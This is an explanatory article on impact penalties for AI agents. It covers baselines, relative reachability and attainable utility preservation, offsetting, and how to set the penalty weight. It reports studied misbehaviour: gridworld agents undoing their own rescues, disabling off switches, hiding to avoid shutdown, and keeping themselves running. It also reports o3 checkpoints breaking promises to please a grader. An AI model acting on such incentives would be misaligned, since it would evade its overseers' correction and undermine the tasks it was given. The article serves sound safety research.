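# How errors in impact penalties change what an AI agent is rewarded for doing

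## What is an impact penalty, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world. The agent still earns reward for doing its task, but the penalty grows as the agent disturbs more along the way, according to a measure the designers chose in advance. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the mid-2010s as a partial answer to side effects, which are harms an agent does because its objective doesn't account for them. An impact penalty is also called an "impact regulariser" or a "side-effects penalty".

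People find it very hard to write down everything they value. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes the main hope behind impact penalties: it should be easier to write down "do the job and otherwise leave things roughly as they were". Most of the difficulty is in defining "roughly".

### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Subtracting reward for a broken vase would address only the vase, and it may not be feasible to list everything else the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. When the reward depends on only a small part of a large environment, disrupting the rest doesn't reduce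 it, so even a tiny gain on the task can make a large disruption worthwhile for the agent. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the world may already reflect what people want. Without some assumption like this, penalizing all change would make little sense.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds to the vase example an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking an egg are both irreversible, but the robot can walk round the vase with only a short delay, while nobody can make an omelette from whole eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but forbid the omelette, however much the designers wanted one. A penalty instead subtracts from the agent's reward, so the agent can still take an irreversible action if the reward for doing so is large enough.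 The penalty must therefore be large enough to outweigh the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in experiments where language-model agents do favours for one another, and some of the favours damage the work of a team that isn't part of the exchange. Penalising the harmful favours cut the rate of harm, among favours set up as traps, from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. This penalty applies to a specific harm, so it is closer to a penalty for breaking the vase than to a penalty on change in general, but some of the reduction in harm still came from the agents doing less.

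### The general form

Most of this literature describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each time t the world is in a state s, which might include the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. The task reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives at each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ.

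The value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows the best policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the best policy, so it equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for a step, as though someone had switched the agent off.

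With an impact penalty, the agent's reward for a step becomes

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

where s is the actual state of the world, b is the state with which the designers compare it, d is a number for how far apart the two are, and λ is the penalty weight. An early version appears in Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, who wrote it for the agent's utility as a whole, U = u − μR, with μ as the weight and R as the impact. Krakovna and colleagues write β for the weight.

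Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that most proposals take this form, which involves three design choices: a baseline to compare outcomes with, a deviation measure for how much they differ from it, and a weight that sets how much task reward one unit of difference is worth. A good choice of one does not make up for a bad choice of another.

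### Compared with what?

The obvious choice for b is the state in which the agent began, called the *starting-state baseline*. But the world also changes without the agent's help, and Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other agents make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld (a toy environment of squares on a board), where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so under the starting-state baseline the agent loses reward when the person eats it. With either of the two main measures below, the agent took the dish off the belt and scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted. An agent with no penalty scored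 0.8.

The *inaction baseline* replaces the starting state with the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. Armstrong and Levinstein used a slightly different comparison, the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. They suggested sending the start-up signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that this "off" world would have a definite probability. Later authors mostly use a policy of repeated no-ops. Doing nothing remains the usual reference point in the side-effects literature, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The drawback of the inaction baseline is that the agent keeps being penalized for a difference it was supposed to make, which can reward it for undoing its own work.

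Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until its last step and then done nothing. This baseline already includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the penalty counts each action only once.

This makes delayed effects hard to penalize. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two steps later. One step after the action the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. Designers can fix this with an *inaction rollout*, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. They run one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, so the penalty for putting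 it on the belt can include the breakage.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Because the penalty compares the agent's effects with that crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### How different? Relative reachability

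A simple way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Let reach(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, defined as the expected value of γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the best route and γᵣ is a discount factor used only to calculate reach. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if no route exists. The *unreachability* measure is d = 1 − reach(s; b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline state. This measure jumps to its maximum of 1 after any irreversible step. An agent therefore gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so once it has broken one, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

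Relative reachability (RR), which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, covers all states rather than the baseline state alone:

d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( reach(b; x) − reach(s; x), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. For each x, the formula takes the reachability of x from the baseline, subtracts its reachability from the actual state, and keeps the difference only if it is a loss. RR is the average of these losses over all states.

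A three-state version of the vase example shows the arithmetic. In state A, the robot is on the near side of the room and the vase is whole. In state B, the robot is on the far side and the vase is whole. In state C, the robot is on the far side and the vase is broken. From A, the robot can take the long way round to B or the short cut to C. It can return from B to A, but it cannot leave C. Every move takes one step, and γᵣ is 0.9. If the robot does nothing in its first step, it stays in A, so A is the baseline state under all three definitions.

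From A, the reachabilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.9. From C they are 0, 0 and 1. The short cut therefore loses 1 for A and 0.9 for B, while C has become easier to reach and adds nothing:

d_RR(C; A) = (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.633

From B the reachabilities are 0.9, 1 and 0.81, since the robot would have to go back through A to reach C. The losses are 0.1, 0 and 0.09, so RR is 0.19/3, or about 0.063. The penalty for the long way round is a tenth of the penalty for the short cut, and it is above zero only because of the discounting. With γᵣ = 1, the measure ignores every change that the agent can reverse, so the penalty for the long way round is zero.

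### How different? Attainable utility preservation

Reachability treats all states alike, although people care much more about some than others. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, starts from goals instead. The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could pursue them. With Qᵢ for the Q-value under auxiliary reward rᵢ, the definitions are

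PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The formula compares each action with a no-op in the same state, so the stepwise inaction baseline is built in. It divides the penalty by SCALE because the size of a Q-value is arbitrary. Multiplying an auxiliary reward by a thousand doesn't change which policy is best for it. If SCALE is the total that the agent could attain after a no-op, the penalty becomes a proportion of that total. This version requires the total to be positive. Designers may instead set SCALE to the PENALTY of some mild action.

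This example uses the same three states, with two auxiliary rewards and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. r₁ gives 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact, and r₂ gives 1 for every step that begins with the robot on the far side. An agent that receives 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the robot does nothing in A, it can still keep the vase whole for good, so Q₁(A, ∅) = 10. It can cross the room one step later, so Q₂(A, ∅) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. If it takes the short cut, it collects one last payment for the whole vase and never another, so Q₁ = 1, and it reaches the far side at once, so Q₂ = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hence

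PENALTY = |1 − 10| + |9 − 8.1| = 9.9 and SCALE = 10 + 8.1 = 18.1

and the measured impact of the short cut is 9.9/18.1, or about 0.547. The long way round leaves Q₁ at 10 and raises Q₂ to 9, which gives 0.9/18.1, or about 0.050.

Suppose the task reward for crossing is 1 and the long way round uses extra battery worth 0.1. The totals for that first step alone are as follows.

| Measure and route | Task reward | Measured impact | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
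|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR, long way round | 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.837 | 0.894 |
| RR, short cut | 1.0 | 0.633 | 0.367 | 0.937 |
| AUP, long way round | 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.850 | 0.895 |
| AUP, short cut | 1.0 | 0.547 | 0.453 | 0.945 |

At λ = 1, the robot scores higher under both penalties by taking the long way round. At λ = 0.1, it scores higher by taking the short cut through the vase, even though both measures correctly rank that route as more damaging.

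Krakovna and colleagues treat RR and AUP as two cases of one family, in which the impact is a weighted sum of differences in value. "Value" can mean the reachability of a state or the attainable total of some reward. An important difference is that RR penalizes only losses in value, while AUP also penalizes gains. This is why AUP penalized the short cut above by 0.9 for putting the robot in a better position to pursue r₂.

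Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains in an agent's abilities, as well as losses, with the case of an agent that expects people to switch it off. If the agent hides in the factory, it keeps all its abilities, which is an enormous gain compared with being switched off. A measure that includes only losses would not penalize it for hiding. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalizing gains can help here, but they note that it also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

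The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designers really want. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, thirty by default, and found that five were enough in their gridworlds. They took this as a sign that the ability to pursue one goal goes together with the ability to pursue many others, though the evidence comes from very small worlds. For a larger environment, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a formula without SCALE and averaged the changes over the auxiliary rewards. This gives the weight λ different units, so a value of λ from one paper can't be used in the other. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still present AUP in its original form, and list among its limitations the lack of a principled way to choose λ to meet a safety target.

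### What "incentive" means here

Papers on impact penalties often say that a penalty gives an agent an "incentive" to do something. They mean that the best plan under the stated objective includes doing it. At λ = 0.1, the robot in the table has an incentive to break the vase only in the sense that the short cut has the highest total. Turner and colleagues write that their concern is "the consequences of the optimal policy", and Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy. Anyone can check claims about incentives by calculating from the objective's formula. These claims don't cover what an agent does because it has learned badly or has not finished learning.

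A trained neural network may not behave like the optimal policy. Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP, later added a warning to an essay on the method that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as the specification of a goal. In Turner's view, reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. A network trained with an impact penalty might have learned a habit of avoiding fragile objects without representing the penalty at all. Such a network could miss a loophole that the optimal policy would exploit. It could also continue the habit in a situation where doing so causes harm and is not optimal under the penalty formula.

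Turner made this argument in 2022 and has since softened part of it. Language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward more easily than the original argument allowed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model. Some documents implied that the grader rewards task completion, and others implied that it rewards honesty. The researchers then measured how often the model broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9%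 of the time after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

So training can push a model towards serving what it believes the grader rewards, at least in a run like this one. That still falls short of computing the best plan under a formula. The gridworld agents in the impact literature come much closer, since some of them plan ahead with a perfect model of their world. Knowing those agents' incentives is nearly enough to predict what they will do. For a large trained network, an incentive is better understood as the direction in which the reward pushes.

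### Three ways to be wrong

The weight can be too low, so that a harmful plan still earns more reward than it loses to the penalty, or too high, so that no useful plan does. The measure can be wrong, as in Lindner and colleagues' example, where a penalty on the mass of a chemical plant's waste favours a small amount of poison over a larger amount of harmless gas. The baseline can also be wrong, so that the agent loses reward for changes it ought to make or allow, or loses none for damage because the alternative was a crash.

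## Why would a penalised agent undo its own good work?

If an agent's task is to prevent some harm, that harm happens in the inaction baseline, so a successful agent loses reward for as long as it prevents the harm. It can often stop the loss by letting the harm happen after all. Researchers call this *offsetting*, where an agent reverses the effects of its own actions to lower the measured impact.

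Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, lists offsetting among the difficulties that could arise if someone asks a very capable AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The patients would have died if the AI had done nothing, so every patient who survives can add to the measured impact.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The designers want it to do that and then stay put.

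The agent receives the reward once, when it rescues the vase. A few steps later, the vase in the inaction world reaches the end of the belt and breaks, while the real one is still whole. From then on, the measured impact is some positive amount d, and the agent receives a penalty of λ·d at every step. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks, the two worlds match again and the penalties stop. The agent keeps its reward because nothing in the objective takes it away.

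Suppose n steps remain when the penalties begin. If the agent leaves the vase safe, its total penalty is λ·d·n. If it puts the vase back, the total is λ·d·k, where k is the number of steps until the vase breaks. Putting it back therefore reduces the penalty by λ·d·(n − k), which is positive for every weight λ above zero. With a reward of 50, d = 0.5, n = 16, k = 4 and no discounting, the totals are as follows.

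| Weight λ | Do nothing | Rescue the vase and leave it safe | Rescue the vase and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 48 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | −30 | 30 |
| 30 | 0 | −190 | −10 |

Raising the weight makes the problem worse. The advantage of putting the vase back is 6 at λ = 1 and 60 at λ = 10. Above λ = 6.25, a lasting rescue scores lower than doing nothing, so the agent gains from rescuing the vase only if it later undoes the rescue. Above λ = 25, no rescue scores higher than doing nothing, and the agent leaves the vase to break on the belt. The vase ends up broken at every positive weight in the table.

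Lowering the penalty weight λ can help, but only if the agent loses some reward by putting the vase back. In this example, putting it back reduces the penalty by 6λ, so if the trip back to the belt used up 1 unit of reward, the agent would not make the trip at weights below 1/6. A weight that low also gives little protection against other side effects, and the limit is even lower in longer episodes.

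### Which measures lead to offsetting

In the experiment, the agent received a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and lost no reward for moving. Each episode lasted 20 steps. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and gave them a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. For each version of the penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They then kept the weight that performed best by the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw, so the penalties that failed did so even at the most favourable of the eight weights.

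They varied whether the measure discounted distant states (γᵣ = 0.99) or not (γᵣ = 1), and whether it counted only losses or both losses and gains. "Attainable utility" in the table is their version of the AUP measure.

| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Discounted? | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | yes | distance back to the baseline | puts the vase back |
| Unreachability | no | distance back to the baseline | leaves it safe |
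| Relative reachability | yes | losses only | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability | yes | losses and gains | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability | no | losses only | leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability | no | losses and gains | puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility | yes | losses only | mixed |
| Attainable utility | yes | losses and gains | puts the vase back |

Krakovna and colleagues think the mixed result probably comes from learning that did not converge. All eight versions left the vase safe with both the starting-state baseline and the stepwise inaction baseline. The starting-state result is unsurprising because the vase is whole at the start. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the penalty introduced the fault here.

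Undiscounted RR that counts only losses avoids the problem because an agent with a whole vase can always break it. The agent can therefore still reach every state that it could reach from the inaction world, where the vase is already broken, so the measured impact of the rescue is zero and there is nothing to offset. Discounting changes this because breaking the vase takes time. If a state with a broken vase is zero steps away in the inaction world but four steps away in the real one, its reachability falls from 1 to 0.99⁴, a loss of about 0.039. This loss is small, but it adds to the agent's penalty at every step. If RR also counts gains, the rescue is penalised even without discounting, because states with a whole vase are reachable in the real world but not in the inaction world.

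This exemption is a weak fix because it also covers every other change the agent could reverse, however slowly. In a gridworld where the agent could disable its off switch, agents penalised with the loss-only versions of RR and attainable utility did so under the inaction baseline, while agents whose penalties also counted gains did not.

Turner and colleagues found the same fault with different agents. In their Offset gridworld, a vase slides towards a wall and disappears if it reaches it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing the vase clear, and a performance score that the agent cannot see drops by 2 if it then puts the vase back. They compared seven agents in an ablation study, an experiment that changes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. RR and "Inaction AUP" failed, while the other five passed, including full AUP and an ordinary agent with no penalty.

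The second failure is more informative because Inaction AUP differs from full AUP only in its baseline, so the baseline must be the cause. Both agents plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model and use the same penalty weight (0.67) and auxiliary values. The RR agent's failure alone would have been weaker evidence, because that agent differed from AUP in several other ways, including its penalty weight of 0.2.

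Both groups designed their gridworlds to expose this fault. Their results show that the incentive exists and that agents which plan or learn well enough will act on it, but not how often an agent would have the opportunity in a larger task.

### Charging for each action once

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the repeated penalty. Suppose the impact measure counts both gains and losses, and D is the measured impact of changing whether the vase breaks. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, an inaction rollout from the real state leaves the vase whole, while one from the baseline state ends with it broken. The agent receives a penalty of λ·D at that step and collects its reward at the same step.

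At the next step, the baseline starts with the vase already off the belt. Doing nothing leaves it there and incurs no penalty. If the agent puts the vase back, the vase breaks in the real rollout but stays whole in the baseline rollout, so the agent incurs the penalty λ·D again. With a reward of r for the rescue, the agent's total is r − λ·D if it leaves the vase off the belt and r − 2λ·D if it puts the vase back. A larger λ now discourages the agent from putting it back, although a λ above r/D would still stop the rescue.

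An agent might still have an incentive to undo its work under this baseline if it can arrange the reversal in advance. Lindner and colleagues write that the baseline removes all offsetting incentives, but that holds only for reversals that need a further action. For example, a machine might take the vase off the belt when the agent presses a button, and then put it back by itself. The agent collects the reward for the rescue. If the measure compares the two rollouts only at some late step, as Turner and colleagues' does, the vase is broken in both, so its rescue adds nothing to the measured impact. A measure that compares the rollouts at every step would still penalise the interval in which the vase was safe. Building such a machine might also have a large measured impact, so this loophole is most useful to an agent that finds one ready-made.

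### The shopper who should close the door

Some offsetting is good. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to a shop. The agent must open the front door to leave the house, but if the door stays open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The designers would like the agent to close the door behind it, which means undoing its own action.

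With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door. When it opens the door, the inaction rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty of λ·D whether or not it later closes the door. Once it is outside, the baseline is a world with an open door and a vase that is about to break, so walking away adds no further penalty, while closing the door takes extra time. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, saving the vase also counts as a new impact, and the agent receives a second penalty of λ·D.

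The original inaction baseline handles this case correctly. If the agent had done nothing, the door would have stayed closed and the vase would not have broken. An agent that leaves the door open therefore incurs a penalty for the difference at every step after the vase breaks. It can avoid most of this penalty by closing the door.

Krakovna and colleagues use the task objective to distinguish good offsetting from bad. The agent should close the door it opened, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop and nobody wants the wind in the house. It should leave the first vase intact, because keeping the vase whole was the purpose of taking it off the belt. But a baseline is calculated only by applying a series of no-ops to a state, so it doesn't reflect the purpose of an action. A baseline that keeps penalising the agent for delayed effects therefore gives it a reason to undo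 both its unwanted side effects and its task, while one that doesn't account for past actions removes that reason in both cases.

Together with the earlier sushi test, in which the agent should leave a person's meal alone, this leaves each baseline with one failure.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | RR and AUP take the sushi away | leaves the vase safe | closes the door |
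| Inaction | leaves the sushi alone | most measures put the vase back | closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi alone | leaves the vase safe | leaves the door open |

The first two columns show experimental results. The door column comes from working through the definitions, because Krakovna and colleagues presented the door as a worked example and did not run agents on it.

Krakovna's view of the baseline changed as a result. The relative reachability paper had favoured the stepwise version because it avoided offsetting, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* recommended comparing with inaction from the start. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said the stepwise baseline no longer seemed a good idea. Daniel Filan, the host, had earlier proposed a similar test with higher stakes, in which an agent builds a nuclear power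 plant, the plant causes pollution, and the designers want the agent to clean up the pollution.

### Paying for the finished state

The 2020 paper's own method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. It assumes that an unknown second task will follow the current one. The second task is to reach some goal state g, and all goal states are equally likely. The agent earns an extra reward according to how quickly it could finish such a task from its current state.

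Taken alone, this would encourage the agent to take the sushi away, because many possible tasks involve sushi. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets the reward for a future task only once both of them have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by saving options that would have disappeared anyway. In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible result, the value of a future task is the smaller of the two reachabilities:

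min( reach(s; g), reach(b; g) ) = reach(b; g) − max( reach(b; g) − reach(s; g), 0 )

The first term on the right depends only on the inaction world, which the agent cannot change. The second is RR's loss for the state g. The method therefore produces the same incentives as RR with the inaction baseline, and an agent using it with discounting would still have a reason to put the rescued vase back.

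To deal with this, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proposes changing the task reward. The agent receives a reward of w for every step the vase is off the belt, rather than a single reward for taking it off. A rescue that lasts n steps is then worth (w − λ·d)·n. If w is greater than λ·d, each further step adds to the total, so the agent leaves the vase off the belt. If w is smaller, the agent never rescues the vase. The agent therefore has no incentive, at any weight, to rescue the vase and then put it back.

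This spreads the reward over the same period as the penalty. It also fits with a problem in the original test, which Krakovna described to AXRP. In the first version of the vase gridworld, the agent repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward. The fix was to arrange the grid so that the agent could never catch up with the vase once it was back on the belt. Krakovna now thinks the test is partly an example of a badly designed reward. On this view, the task reward should cover achieving a result and maintaining it, while the impact penalty should cover things the agent ought to leave alone.

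The paper's experiments don't test this proposal, because none of their grids gives the agent a reason to undo its task. They check for interference with the sushi and for three kinds of side effect: breaking a vase that stands in the way, pushing a box into a corner, and trapping boxes while collecting coins. With exact calculations, the method with the reference agent avoided all of these in the grids where the researchers could run it. The agent took the sushi in every episode when the method lacked the reference agent. A neural-network approximation was less reliable, averaging 0.12 side effects per episode with the vase and 1.04 in the grid with three boxes. In the three-box grid, an agent with no extra reward caused three side effects, and the exact method ran out of memory. The proof that the method avoids interference covers only deterministic worlds.

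Lindner and colleagues, who examined the difference between good and bad offsetting in more detail, have three objections to rewarding the agent for the finished state.

The reward w may be so large that the agent accepts harm to earn it. Suppose the finished state involves a wanted change that measures d₁ and a harmful one that measures d₂. w must exceed λ·d₁ for the wanted change to be worth keeping, but must be below λ·(d₁ + d₂) for the agent to refuse the two changes together. If d₂ is much smaller than d₁, this range is narrow, and the designers would have to know both limits to set w within it. The penalty still favours a less harmful way of finishing the task if one exists. The objection applies when there is no such way, or when finding one would lose the agent more reward than the smaller penalty would save.

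Many tasks also have no finished state. The AI in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, for example, earns reward in proportion to the rate of production. Production is never complete, so there is no state in which the designers could start rewarding the agent for leaving things as they are.

Their last objection is that the proposal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running after its work is done. An agent rewarded only once has nothing more to earn after it finishes, but one that receives w at every step stands to lose (w − λ·d)·n if someone switches it off with n steps to go. A measure that counts gains might discourage this, and Turner and colleagues' Inaction AUP agent did leave its off switch alone. In that test, however, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent had no later rewards to protect, so we can infer little from this result about an agent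 that does.

The most serious of the three objections is that some tasks have no finished state, which rules the proposal out for those tasks. The other two objections depend on the size of the reward. Filan raised a further difficulty on AXRP. People want a cure for cancer because of all its consequences, such as longer lives and whatever the patients do with them, and a designer can't put all of those into a reward function. Krakovna agreed that it would be hard to list the good consequences and to tell them apart from side effects, and said of the baseline, "I don't have a good answer for what is the right choice."

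### Telling good offsetting from bad

In the same interview, Krakovna mentioned a possible compromise that she called a bit hacky. The designers could use the inaction baseline until the agent completes its task and then reset it, so that "doing nothing" afterwards means doing nothing from the completed state. This handles both toy cases. The agent that rescues the vase gets its reward at once, so the baseline resets to a world where the vase is safe, and the agent would be penalised for putting it back. The shopper gets no reward until it reaches the shop, so the penalty for leaving the door open applies until then. The power plant is harder because, if the reward comes when the plant starts up, the reset makes later pollution part of the baseline, unless the designers also penalise effects that are still on their way at that moment. Like the finished-state reward, the reset also needs a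 recognisable point of completion.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. If a task has a goal state, its consequences are whatever the arrows from that state lead to. The baseline would protect these consequences and allow the agent to offset everything else. The vase stays whole because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent must leave it whole. The open door comes before the agent's arrival at the shop and is not a consequence of it, so the agent may close the door.

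The designers would need such a graph, which would be hard to build outside a toy world, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem. The graph can also only separate means from consequences, not show which consequences people want. Pollution follows from the working power plant just as electricity does, so a baseline that protected all the consequences of the task would protect the pollution too.

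That 2021 paper called offsetting "still an unsolved problem", and little work since then seems to have taken it up directly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which describes an agent that imagines the results of its decisions before acting, adopts the stepwise baseline for the usual reason that it avoids penalising the same action several times. Overman and Bayati extend AUP by allowing other scoring functions in place of Q-values and by adjusting λ during use. Neither change addresses the difference between closing the door and putting the vase back.

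*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay and should keep the plausible objectives attainable until then. An agent rewarded only for keeping options open would get both toy cases right, since an intact vase leaves more options than a broken one, whether the threat is a belt or the wind. But it would also be inclined to take the sushi, as the future-tasks agent did without its reference agent.

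Naiff and Goel give the fullest later discussion in their 2023 review, where they suggest sorting offsets by time. The agent would choose a plan for a limited number of steps, and the penalty would compare the outcome with doing nothing over that same window. Within the window, the agent could undo its own actions, such as closing a door it had opened. Changes from before the window would already be part of the baseline, so the agent would have no reason to reverse them. Naiff and Goel consider late reversals more dangerous because other people may have made decisions that rely on the change. Removing a bridge ten years after it was built would do far more damage than removing it on the day it was finished.

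This would limit the harm from bad offsetting, and Naiff and Goel argue that undesirable offsets over a short period may not matter much. However, it doesn't separate good offsetting from bad, and effects that arrive after the window would still go unpenalised. In the gridworld, the agent needs only a few steps to put the vase back, so a window long enough for the shopper to close the door could easily be long enough for that too.

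## When does a harmful plan pay despite the penalty?

Even when the baseline and the measure both work as intended, a harmful plan can still give the agent the highest reward after the penalty if the penalty weight is too low. How high the weight has to be depends on the agent's other options.

### Two plans

Treat a whole plan as a single choice. Let u be its task value, the total task reward the agent expects from it, and let I be its total measured impact. The agent's total for the plan is u − λ·I. Suppose plan 2 has both more task value and more measured impact than plan 1. The agent prefers plan 2 when

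u₂ − λ·I₂ > u₁ − λ·I₁

which rearranges to

λ < (u₂ − u₁) / (I₂ − I₁)

The agent therefore chooses the higher-impact plan whenever the weight is below the extra task value divided by the extra measured impact.

In the earlier vase example, the robot's shortcut was worth 0.1 more than the long way round, and its measured impact under RR was 0.57 higher. The robot therefore breaks the vase at any penalty weight λ below 0.1/0.57, or about 0.18. Under AUP the difference in measured impact is 0.497, so the threshold is about 0.20. This is why the robot spared the vase at λ = 1 and broke it at λ = 0.1.

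Whether a harmful plan scores higher than a harmless one depends only on how much their rewards and penalties differ. A harmful plan with an enormous measured impact can still score higher if the harmless plan's measured impact is nearly as large.

### Three plans and a safe range

Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a modest plan that does the job acceptably, or carry out a harmful plan that does it better.

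| Plan | Task value | Measured impact | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1.2 | Total at λ = 4 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4 | −2 |
| Harmful plan | 20 | 13 | 13.5 | 4.4 | −32 | −110 |

The harmful plan has 12 more task value than the modest plan and 12 more measured impact, so the agent switches between them at a penalty weight of λ = 12/12 = 1. The modest plan has 8 more task value than doing nothing and 1 more measured impact, so that switch comes at λ = 8/1 = 8. The harmful plan therefore earns the most reward below 1, the modest plan from 1 to 8, and doing nothing above 8. The weights from 1 to 8 are the *safe and useful range*. Its lower end is the *threshold weight*, the smallest weight at which the agent chooses no harmful plan, assuming that it settles ties in favour of the plan with less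 impact.

Overman and Bayati prove that a high enough weight exists for any finite set of states and actions, by comparing each action with doing nothing. Doing nothing has some task value u₀ and no measured impact. By the two-plan rule, an action a scores no higher than doing nothing once λ reaches (u(a) − u₀)/I(a). The largest of these ratios covers all the actions at once:

λ̄ = maxₐ (u(a) − u₀) / I(a)

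If all the ratios are negative, λ̄ is 0. If there are many states, λ̄ is the largest value across them. In the example, the ratio is 8 for the modest plan and 20/13, or about 1.54, for the harmful one, so λ̄ is 8, which is the top of the safe and useful range. At that weight the agent does nothing, which counts as safe only because Overman and Bayati assume that doing nothing is harmless.

They also give a smaller weight, B/κ, for when only the harmful actions need to be excluded. B is the most task value that any action adds to doing nothing, and κ is the smallest measured impact of any harmful action. Here B/κ is again 20/13, or about 1.54. This is higher than the true threshold of 1 because it doesn't account for the modest plan. At weights between 1 and 1.54, the harmful plan scores higher than doing nothing, but the modest plan scores higher than both.

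The designers therefore need a lower weight when a good harmless plan is available. Suppose they set λ at 1.2 and the agent chooses the modest plan. If a tool then breaks and makes the modest plan impossible, the agent chooses the harmful plan, which scores 4.4, over doing nothing. With a weight of 1.54 or more, it would have avoided the harmful plan in both situations.

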